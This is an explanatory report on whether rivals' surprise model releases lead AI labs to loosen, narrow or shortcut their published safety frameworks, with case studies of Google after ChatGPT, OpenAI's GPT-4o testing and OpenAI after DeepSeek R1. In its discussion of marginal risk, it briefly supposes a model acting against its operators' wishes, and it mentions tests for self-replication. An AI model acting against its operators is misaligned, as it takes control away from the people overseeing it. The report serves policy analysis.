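# Do rivals' surprise releases weaken AI labs' published safety commitments?

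## What the labs promised and how a rival's release could weaken it

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, publish safety frameworks. In these documents, they promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have a framework, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, covers twelve companies in all. The promises were voluntary at first, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

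The same companies compete for customers, staff and money. In its framework, a lab sets out what it will do if its own tests come out badly. It usually includes much less about what it will do if those tests are unfinished when a rival releases something stronger than anyone expected.

### The parts of a framework

A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that does AI research as well as a human expert. Labs run evaluations to test how near a model is to a threshold, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and others, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limit what users can get out of the model. The framework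 also includes a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or hold back release if the required safeguards are not ready.

METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. These conditions vary considerably in strength. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it encounters a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they name makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

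Anthropic (2023), the first of these policies, took effect on 19 September 2023 and specified both the tests and what would follow from their results. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would succeed at half of a list of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware), and also every three months. It aimed to set the warning threshold a sixfold margin below the real danger level, so that a model could not pass that level between two tests.

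If a test raised an alarm and the ASL-3 security measures already existed, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause training while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would design new tests and update the policy before resuming; if not, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

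Something close to this happened in May 2025, at the launch of Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better on the key evaluations than its predecessor, and Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3 protection. Anthropic had not shown that the model was over the threshold, but its policy required the protection unless it could show that the model was safely below it. So it released Opus 4 with new filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic didn't have to pause because it had started on the safeguards before it needed them, which made its promise fairly easy to keep. A rival's release puts such a promise under strain when the safeguards are late and competitors are moving ahead.

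### From the first policy to Seoul

Anthropic credited the idea behind its policy to the researcher Paul Christiano and to METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals. A week later, METR published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which aimed the idea at both people who thought AI extremely dangerous and people who thought the worry premature. Development would halt if dangerous abilities appeared, but not before. This depended on the tests being accurate, which METR warned was a big assumption. METR also expected voluntary promises to fall short and did not want governments to treat them as a substitute for regulation.

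The British government took up the idea as "responsible capability scaling". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed this and described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. OpenAI adopted its own document, the Preparedness Framework, before the end of 2023. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include all the large American labs, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

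Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds for intolerable risk and a plan for what to do on reaching them. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has its own pause commitment. In the extreme, the companies will not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The text makes no exception for a company whose rival has gone ahead. But each company chooses its own thresholds and may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. Labs have often made such changes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

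The designers of the first frameworks anticipated the problem of rivals. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed on, and it suggested an early form of the now familiar competitor clause, which lets a lab's duties depend on what its rivals do. METR's conditions were strict. The lab would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic wrote a narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A rival's release of a better chatbot would fall far short of that. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This is the only clause in the 2023 policy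 that deals directly with the commercial cost of keeping the other commitments.

### Release shocks and four kinds of weakening

A release shock is a rival's release that is both stronger than expected and important enough to change a lab's plans. Both halves matter. Frontier labs compete every month of the year, and that steady pressure may well wear promises down, but it has no date, so it is very hard to connect to any particular decision. A big launch that everyone saw coming has a date, yet the other labs had time to fit their testing around it. Only with a shock does a lab find itself holding a schedule that it made on assumptions which stopped being true overnight. (What surprised the newspapers did not necessarily surprise the labs, which hear things, so whether a given release counts as a shock is often arguable.)

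Weakening, the other half of the question, takes four forms:

- A lab loosens the text, as Anthropic did when it removed its pause commitment in February 2026.
- A lab reads the text more narrowly. Imagine one that promised tests before every "new" model and then ships a much stronger model as an update to the old one.
- A lab breaks the promise. IBM signed at Seoul, but according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* it has only summarised its existing practices and has not published a framework for severe risks.
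- A lab does less testing while keeping to the letter of its promise. Imagine outside testers who had four weeks with the last model and get one week with the next, under a framework that never named a number.

The boundaries between these forms of weakening are unclear. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, a finding repeated in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Whether they had broken the promise or were only late in keeping it depends on how much time one allows them. Outsiders can spot a loosened commitment by comparing the old and new texts, but they may be unable to detect thinner testing unless the lab gives the dates and hours of testing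 in its system card, the safety report it publishes with a model.

### What one more month of testing costs

An invented example shows why a rival's release might matter even to a lab whose managers are sincere. A lab has finished a model and is deciding whether to test it for another month. The model would bring in $40 million a month more than the old one. No rival has anything as good, so customers will wait, and the delay costs the lab $40 million.

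Suppose the extra month of testing would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm avoided is $1 billion, most of which would fall on other people. The lab's own share, through lawsuits, fines and lost business, is perhaps a tenth, or $100 million. (For the largest disasters the share must be small, since a company cannot lose more than it is worth.) The testing costs the lab $40 million, which is less than the $100 million it expects to save, so the lab tests.

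If a rival now releases an equally capable model, customers worth $30 million a month will leave during the delay and stay away for ten months on average. That adds $300 million to the cost of the delay.

| | Before the rival's release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the lab of one more month | $40 million | $340 million |
| Harm avoided, lab's own share | $100 million | $100 million |
| Harm avoided, everyone | $1 billion | $1 billion |
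| What pays for the lab | Test | Release |

The rival's release changes the test's net value to the lab from positive to negative, but the danger and the test's value to the public are the same in both columns. Society now loses less from the delay, because the $300 million goes to the rival rather than disappearing, and customers who want a model this good can already buy one.

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how a rival's release can affect a lab's decision. With these costs, a lab that bore less than 4% of the harm would skip the extra test with or without the release, and one that bore more than 34% would run it either way. The release changes the decision only for labs in between. It can also make a lab more willing to test. If the rival's model is clearly better, rushing out a weaker one wins back few customers, so the lab may as well use the month for testing.

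In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the lawyer Nicholas Felstead (2025) argues that AI labs face what economists call a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting. He argues that fierce competition distorts the costs and benefits of building AI responsibly. He also quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Under that promise, a rival's progress is supposed to trigger cooperation. However, the promise depends on OpenAI judging the rival to be value-aligned, which leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion.

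### The marginal risk argument

So far the rival's release has changed only what a delay costs, but it may also change how much harm the delay prevents. If the rival's model has no safeguards, a would-be attacker whom the first lab turns away can go to the rival, so the first lab's safeguards prevent less harm. If the expected harm avoided falls from $1 billion to $200 million, the lab's tenth is $20 million, which is less than the extra month would have cost even before the rival's release.

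This is the argument from marginal risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Some companies describe the risk they will tolerate in these terms. The argument is often correct for misuse, but it does not apply to a model that acts against its operators' wishes, because a second such model adds its own danger to that of the first.

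How much a rival's release can change a lab's duties depends on the baseline against which the lab measures its own model. In the clauses that METR collected, OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice bioweapon maker against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI. A rival's release can't change either baseline. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and on a plain reading the answer can become no once another developer's model would do the same. Other developers can still affect Google DeepMind's security measures, because it can accept a level of security that matches what they apply to similar models.

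Labs can justify dropping their safeguards by citing one another. Suppose three labs have equally capable models. If all three keep their safeguards, an attacker can't get an unguarded model from any of them. Once one lab drops its safeguards, the second can truthfully claim that its own now achieve little, and the third can then cite both. The lack of safeguards they cite is partly the result of their own decisions. In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline, expressly to avoid a "race to the bottom". A lab making this argument also needs proof that the rival's model is equivalent and unguarded, and hardly anyone has tested the model in the first days after a surprise release.

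### Racing down and racing up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build the first powerful AI as a game between several teams. Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The higher µ is, the more the result depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

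When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

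The surprising result is about information. Working through the formulas for a few cases gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions the narrower its lead over the second team. In the first row, where enmity is at its maximum, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the opposite is true in the third row, where enmity is low and skill counts for little.

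A surprise release provides this kind of information. In this model, a leader that learns it has lost its lead would take fewer precautions, and one that learns its nearest rival is further behind than it feared would take more. This gives a reason to expect an effect but little idea of its size. The race in the model has a single prize and then ends, whereas real labs sell competing AI systems at the same time and release new ones every few months. The teams in the model also make no public promises that they would be embarrassed to break.

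Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that some responsible practice is workable and the market then pushes other labs to copy it. His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins because of a certain practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media. He grants that a race to the bottom is "very real", and that his own strategy has a drawback, because a lab has the most influence when it leads, and leading speeds up the whole field.

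Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he is the only source for the recruiting stories. The spread of frameworks from one company to twelve in a little over two years does fit his account, although the governments at Seoul also contributed. Bengio and colleagues caution that evidence that these practices reduce risk in the real world is still limited. The two races may also run at different speeds. Job candidates and customers reward a good reputation over months and years, while a release shock forces a decision within days or weeks. It is quite possible for the first race to strengthen a lab's safety commitments and the second to weaken them.

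Sorting this out takes cases, and for each of them four questions need answers:

1. What had the lab promised, in the text that was in force on the day?
2. What changed: the wording, the reading of it, the lab's compliance, or the amount of testing?
3. When did it change relative to the rival's release? A change that came first cannot be an effect of the release, and one that came a few days later may have been months in preparation.
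4. What evidence is there about the reason? A lab's own explanation is worth something, particularly when it is an unflattering one. Drafts, internal messages and staff testimony from before the release are worth more, and so is the behaviour of other labs that faced the same shock and did not move.

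## Google after ChatGPT and OpenAI before Google's conference, 2022 to 2024

When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, no lab had published a safety framework. Google's closest equivalent was its AI Principles, a short list of promises from June 2018 that applied to all its AI work. In *AI at Google: our principles*, Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The promises included avoiding unfair bias and building and testing AI for safety. Google also ruled out four kinds of application, including weapons.

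Google promised to design its systems to be "appropriately cautious", to try to follow best practice in safety research, and to test in constrained environments "in appropriate cases". It didn't name a test or say how long testing should last. It would therefore be hard to prove that Google had broken this promise by launching a product, unless the product was remarkably bad.

### Google's reviews before ChatGPT

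The review process was more definite. Six months after publishing the principles, Google described three groups that would apply them: a responsible innovation team for first assessments, a group of senior experts, and a council of senior executives. By 2022 a product team could request a review before launch, and the reviewers could approve the product, approve it with conditions, or reject it. The executives made the final decision on new applications that might affect several products, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*.

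Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that the company decided not to release its image generator Imagen to the public without further safeguards, and that LaMDA, the language model that later powered Google's chatbot Bard, went through eleven separate reviews. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, the Associated Press asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, whether the company should let people mass-produce AI content without any controls. "No, not at this stage," he answered, adding that driving such a change would not be a responsible thing for Google to do (Fortune, 2023).

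### The "code red"

The council of executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, according to a January 2023 New York Times report republished in the Deccan Herald. The Times, which had seen a slide presentation of Google's plans, reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai had declared a "code red" and that Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products that year. Google's priorities for a planned demonstration of search with a chatbot included getting facts right and ensuring safety. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous and false output rather than prevent it. The Times also reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take and had set up a "green lane" for faster ethics reviews. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised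 that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models grew more powerful.

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, gave a similar message to the executives on the council that ran the reviews, telling them to fast-track AI projects, according to Jen Gennai, the head of the responsible innovation team, who was at the meeting. Gennai said some of the executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. The Times heard a recording of her later describing the meeting to her staff and reported it in an article that also appears as Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

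In December, Gennai told the reviewers that they might have to compromise too. Google scores its products for readiness in several categories. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but she suggested that fairness might not have to reach 99%, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation available in Insurance Journal, reports her remarks and draws on accounts from 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Outsiders would need pass marks like these to measure whether a standard had weakened, but Google kept them internal.

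### Bard's launch

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023 as an "experimental conversational A.I. service" (Fortune, 2023). Google asked employees to try it before the public did. One called it "a pathological liar", according to screenshots that Bloomberg reviewed. Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February an employee wrote in an internal group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

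In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended that Google block the launch. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Gennai disputed part of this account. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks to the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should proceed. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who chose a limited launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers.

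Google wrote in its summary of the process that reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" an application, which is hard to reconcile with Gennai's point about experiments. Under the same summary, though, senior executives make the decision if several products might be affected, and Google could argue that Bard was such a case. So Google may well have followed its procedure. But even on Gennai's account, calling Bard an experiment meant that the first group of reviewers could no longer recommend against it. That reading of the rules is narrower than the one in Google's summary, and it came less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

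In Hard Fork's podcast episode *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), Pichai denied issuing a code red himself but allowed that others at Google might have sent emails using the phrase. He described the green lane as a way to clear bottlenecks in a big company and called the commitment to safety "unwavering". He said Bard ran on one of Google's smaller models because he wanted to be sure that Google could handle a stronger one before releasing it. This was a real precaution, and it made Bard look worse next to ChatGPT. In a statement to the US Senate, Google's Tulsee Doshi wrote that the company had "significantly expanded" its reviews of early-stage AI projects, but Google could well have held more reviews while giving each one less power to stop a launch.

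### How far ChatGPT was the cause

The evidence that Google changed course because of ChatGPT is strong compared with most evidence on this subject. Much of it consists of slides, screenshots and a recording, several of which date from the weeks when Google changed course. The most damaging claim, that Gennai cut a recommendation to block Bard, comes from unnamed people, although she confirms that she edited the document.

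It's less clear what exactly surprised Google. Pichai said on the podcast that Google had followed OpenAI's earlier models and knew how good its team was, but was surprised by how much users liked ChatGPT. Google already had a comparable chatbot in limited testing. In December 2022 it learned that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, at least when the chatbot came from OpenAI.

Pichai has also said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that the product still had a lot of issues at the time. The remark appears in Goldman's *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (2025), an article about OpenAI's own "code red" in December 2025. If he was counting from ChatGPT's release, Google would have launched at about the time Bard came out anyway. In that case, ChatGPT may have affected the launch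 date less than it affected how many faults Google would tolerate in the product.

Other factors also weakened ethics work at Google. The company had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team by early 2021. In January 2023 it cut about 12,000 jobs, and the responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary.

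Microsoft is a useful comparison because it worked with OpenAI and had seen the technology early. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided over the summer of 2022 that AI was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October, a month before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft moved most members of one of its main ethics teams to other groups. At least one large company therefore reduced an ethics team without being prompted by a rival's surprise release, though the Times found that ChatGPT's success later made both Microsoft and Google more willing to take risks.

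### GPT-4o and a launch date in May

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. Google opened its annual developer conference, Google I/O, the next day.

By then, OpenAI had made more specific promises than those in Google's principles. In the summer of 2023, it promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. More than a dozen companies made such voluntary commitments, which the White House said covered independent safety testing and public transparency. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. If the risks looked high enough, the framework called for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, and outside auditors. A Safety Advisory Group would then receive a scorecard of the risks and advise the company's leaders. This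 description comes from a July 2024 Washington Post investigation, which ran in the Sun Journal.

Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers fit the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

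The Post gave no reason for the date, but sources in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) said that OpenAI knew Google was about to show a model with similar abilities at I/O and wanted to take attention away from Google. According to one source, the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. They begged Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she told them the date could not move.

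### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who spoke to the Post as an unnamed company representative, confirmed that the tests had taken one week. He thought that was enough time, but he admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and said the team had afterwards agreed not to do it that way again.

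He also said that in April the team saw that time would be short and agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could start as soon as the model arrived. The fallback was sensible because it let OpenAI keep the date without releasing a model that had failed, but it would have helped much less with a danger that nobody had time to notice.

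A source told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI had not fully finished or verified its tests of GPT-4o by launch day and relied on a preliminary finding that the model was safe. Later, a researcher found that GPT-4o might score "high" for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated it "medium" and had promised not to release any model that scored "high". OpenAI answered that the later tests used a flawed method and that "medium" was correct.

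Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on who is right. If it finished the tests in a week, it kept the promise, though with less testing than its staff wanted, but if it launched before the tests were finished, it arguably broke it.

Almost everything known about GPT-4o's testing comes from anonymous sources, including OpenAI's own representative. The best-supported detail is that the testing took a week, because OpenAI's critics and its representative agree on it. The evidence for a link to Google is weaker, because it depends on anonymous sources and OpenAI denies it, although launching one day before Google's conference does suggest a link. The two articles may also not be independent evidence, because their reporters may have spoken to the same people.

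### Surprise and scheduling

Only ChatGPT counts as a release shock, because Google was responding to a launch it had not expected. OpenAI was trying to release GPT-4o before Google's conference, which was already on the public calendar. The GPT-4o case is therefore evidence that competition can shorten testing, but it provides little evidence about the effect of surprise.

OpenAI's team knew in April that time for testing would be short, but it did not yet have the finished model. Once OpenAI had fixed the launch date, every delay in finishing the model reduced the time for testing. This suggests that a lab cannot always fit its testing around a rival launch, even one it sees coming. A fixed launch date can shorten testing if the model is late, just as a surprise can by bringing the launch forward.

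The I/O conference probably explains why OpenAI chose 13 May better than it explains the hurry. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, had already noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model built for harder reasoning. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman had pushed for a fast release largely to impress investors during a funding round, over the objections of staff who thought o1 was not ready. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee replied that the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely. The reported pressure came from investors, who wanted to see OpenAI ahead of its competitors, rather than from a particular rival launch. Reports of even shorter tests followed in April 2025.

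Neither company loosened its published promises in these months. Google's *Responsible AI*, a look back at 2022, still described "rigorous testing and ethics reviews" as necessary. A copy of Google's *AI Principles* from May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o, repeats the 2018 safety promise word for word. OpenAI did not change its Preparedness Framework until April 2025. The policy texts alone don't show what happened at either company.

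The public learned of the one-week test two months after GPT-4o's launch, and of the alleged connection with Google in late September, from the Wall Street Journal. Kahn and colleagues' sources asked for anonymity because they feared breaking the non-disclosure clauses in their contracts. In June 2024, between the launch and the first report, current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from such clauses so they could warn regulators and the public about risks.

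## DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's competitor clause, January to April 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had pioneered this kind of model with o1, whose full version had been on sale for about six weeks. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests, at less than a twentieth of the price. DeepSeek also published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run R1 privately and train away its safeguards. DeepSeek had not published a safety framework or signed the Seoul commitments.

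R1 was only partly a surprise. DeepSeek had previewed it in November and in December released the underlying model, V3, with a report that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases, a caveat that many retellings omitted. But few people expected a company working under American export controls on chips to catch up so soon and then give the result away. On 27 January, with DeepSeek's chatbot at the top of Apple's US download chart, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a one-day record.

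That day Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive, particularly for its price, and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later, answering questions on Reddit, he predicted that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years. R1 therefore counts as a release shock by Altman's own account, which is better evidence than most cases offer. But he didn't say which releases he meant or whether OpenAI would cut tests to release them sooner.

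### What OpenAI released next

| Date in 2025 | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Operator, an agent that uses a web browser | Same day |
| 31 January | o3-mini, a small reasoning model | Same day |
| 2 February | Deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports | 25 February, 23 days later |
| 27 February | GPT-4.5 | Same day |
| 14 April | GPT-4.1 | None |
| 16 April | o3 and o4-mini | Same day |

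R1 had little influence on some of these launches. Operator came out before Altman's post. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman announced that o3-mini was finished and would ship in a couple of weeks, which it did.

Deep research is the most likely candidate for a launch that OpenAI brought forward. It went on sale six days after Altman's post, to subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI published the system card 23 days later, when it extended the product to cheaper plans. OpenAI said it had finished its safety testing before the first launch, so perhaps only the card was late. But in the card OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats, and until it was published, buyers could not read that warning or check the tests behind it.

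OpenAI's handling of o3 is hard to explain as a simple rush to answer R1, because the company shelved what was then its strongest model. It had shown o3 in December 2024 and invited outside researchers to apply to test it and o3-mini. In February, about two weeks after promising to pull releases forward, Altman cancelled o3's separate launch and planned to fold the model into GPT-5. He reversed that decision on 4 April.

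### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. When the news site TechCrunch asked why, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate card. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, objected that publishing safety results alongside a launch had become common practice and that OpenAI had committed to it at Seoul. The Seoul text calls for companies to be open about how they apply their frameworks but sets no deadline for reporting on each model.

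OpenAI's argument about danger was reasonable. It had already tested o1 and o3-mini, which reason better than GPT-4.1, and a model that is weaker at reasoning probably doesn't have a dangerous ability that those two lacked. Its claim that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model is harder to accept. OpenAI's launch announcement reported that GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, against 38% for GPT-4.5. Yet *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published the day after GPT-4.1's launch, lists GPT-4.5 among the models for which the company had published findings "with each frontier model release". The same list includes deep research, although OpenAI published its findings on that model 23 days after launch.

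OpenAI interpreted its promise more narrowly, without rewriting it, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Outsiders can't settle whether that interpretation was fair, because OpenAI has never published a definition of a frontier model precise enough to decide the case. There is also no evidence linking the decision to R1. GPT-4.1 came out twelve weeks after R1, and OpenAI gave a technical reason for omitting the card.

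### The Financial Times report

On 11 April, three days before GPT-4.1's launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, with fewer resources and less thorough tests than before. By comparison, testers had examined GPT-4 for six months before its release in March 2023.

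The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports two more of the newspaper's findings. OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, in which staff first fine-tune the model. A determined attacker could use fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data, to bring out a dangerous skill. The newspaper found that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for instance, described a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving one biological task and gave no such result for any newer model.

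OpenAI had also run some tests on checkpoints, copies of a model saved before its training is finished. A former member of the technical staff called this bad practice, because the public gets a model that nobody tested in its final form. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, which it could have shown by publishing the scores of both.

OpenAI credited automation for the shorter testing schedule. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that there is no agreed standard for tests such as fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson said descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair" and pointed to the new version of the framework, which OpenAI published the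 same day Obsolete's article appeared.

Automation can save a lot of time on tests of thousands of written questions, but much less on a trial in which people with little training attempt a laboratory procedure with the model's help. So the number of days alone doesn't show how much testing OpenAI lost, and a fair comparison would need a list of the tests run on each model.

### Which rivals the sources blamed

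Investing.com presented the cuts as part of a race "especially amid heightened competition from new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek". The article gives this as its own background and does not attribute it to the eight people. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Readers of the version that mentioned DeepSeek could easily have concluded that OpenAI's own testers had blamed R1.

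The dates also weaken the link between R1 and OpenAI's shorter testing. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in about a week in May 2024, eight months before R1. Most of the fall from six months to a few days had already happened, so R1 can at most explain why testing stayed short or shrank a little more. The sources also described a constant wish to keep up with several companies, which would have existed without a surprise release. R1 probably added to that pressure, since Altman had said he would bring releases forward and testing time is one of the few things a lab can cut late in a project. But no public evidence links R1 to any particular test that OpenAI shortened or skipped.

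### The new framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, one day before it launched o3, which it judged under the new rules. It kept two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. Before a High model is released, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs them during development as well. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt development until it had.

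Several promises became weaker:

- The first version promised tests on fine-tuned models. The second mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights.
- Under the first version, independent third parties would audit the results. Under the second, outsiders test a model if OpenAI decides that the release warrants it and if testing is "available and feasible".
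- OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the category behind the dispute over GPT-4o's rating a year earlier. It said it would handle the problem through its rules for users and for the models' behaviour.

The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had ignored its fine-tuning and audit promises while they were in force. He called the new wording on outside testing "weaker but more honest". If he is right, OpenAI broke these promises before deleting them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The word "quietly" is fair for fine-tuning, since the framework's list of changes describes the new approach to testing but omits the removal of the old promise.

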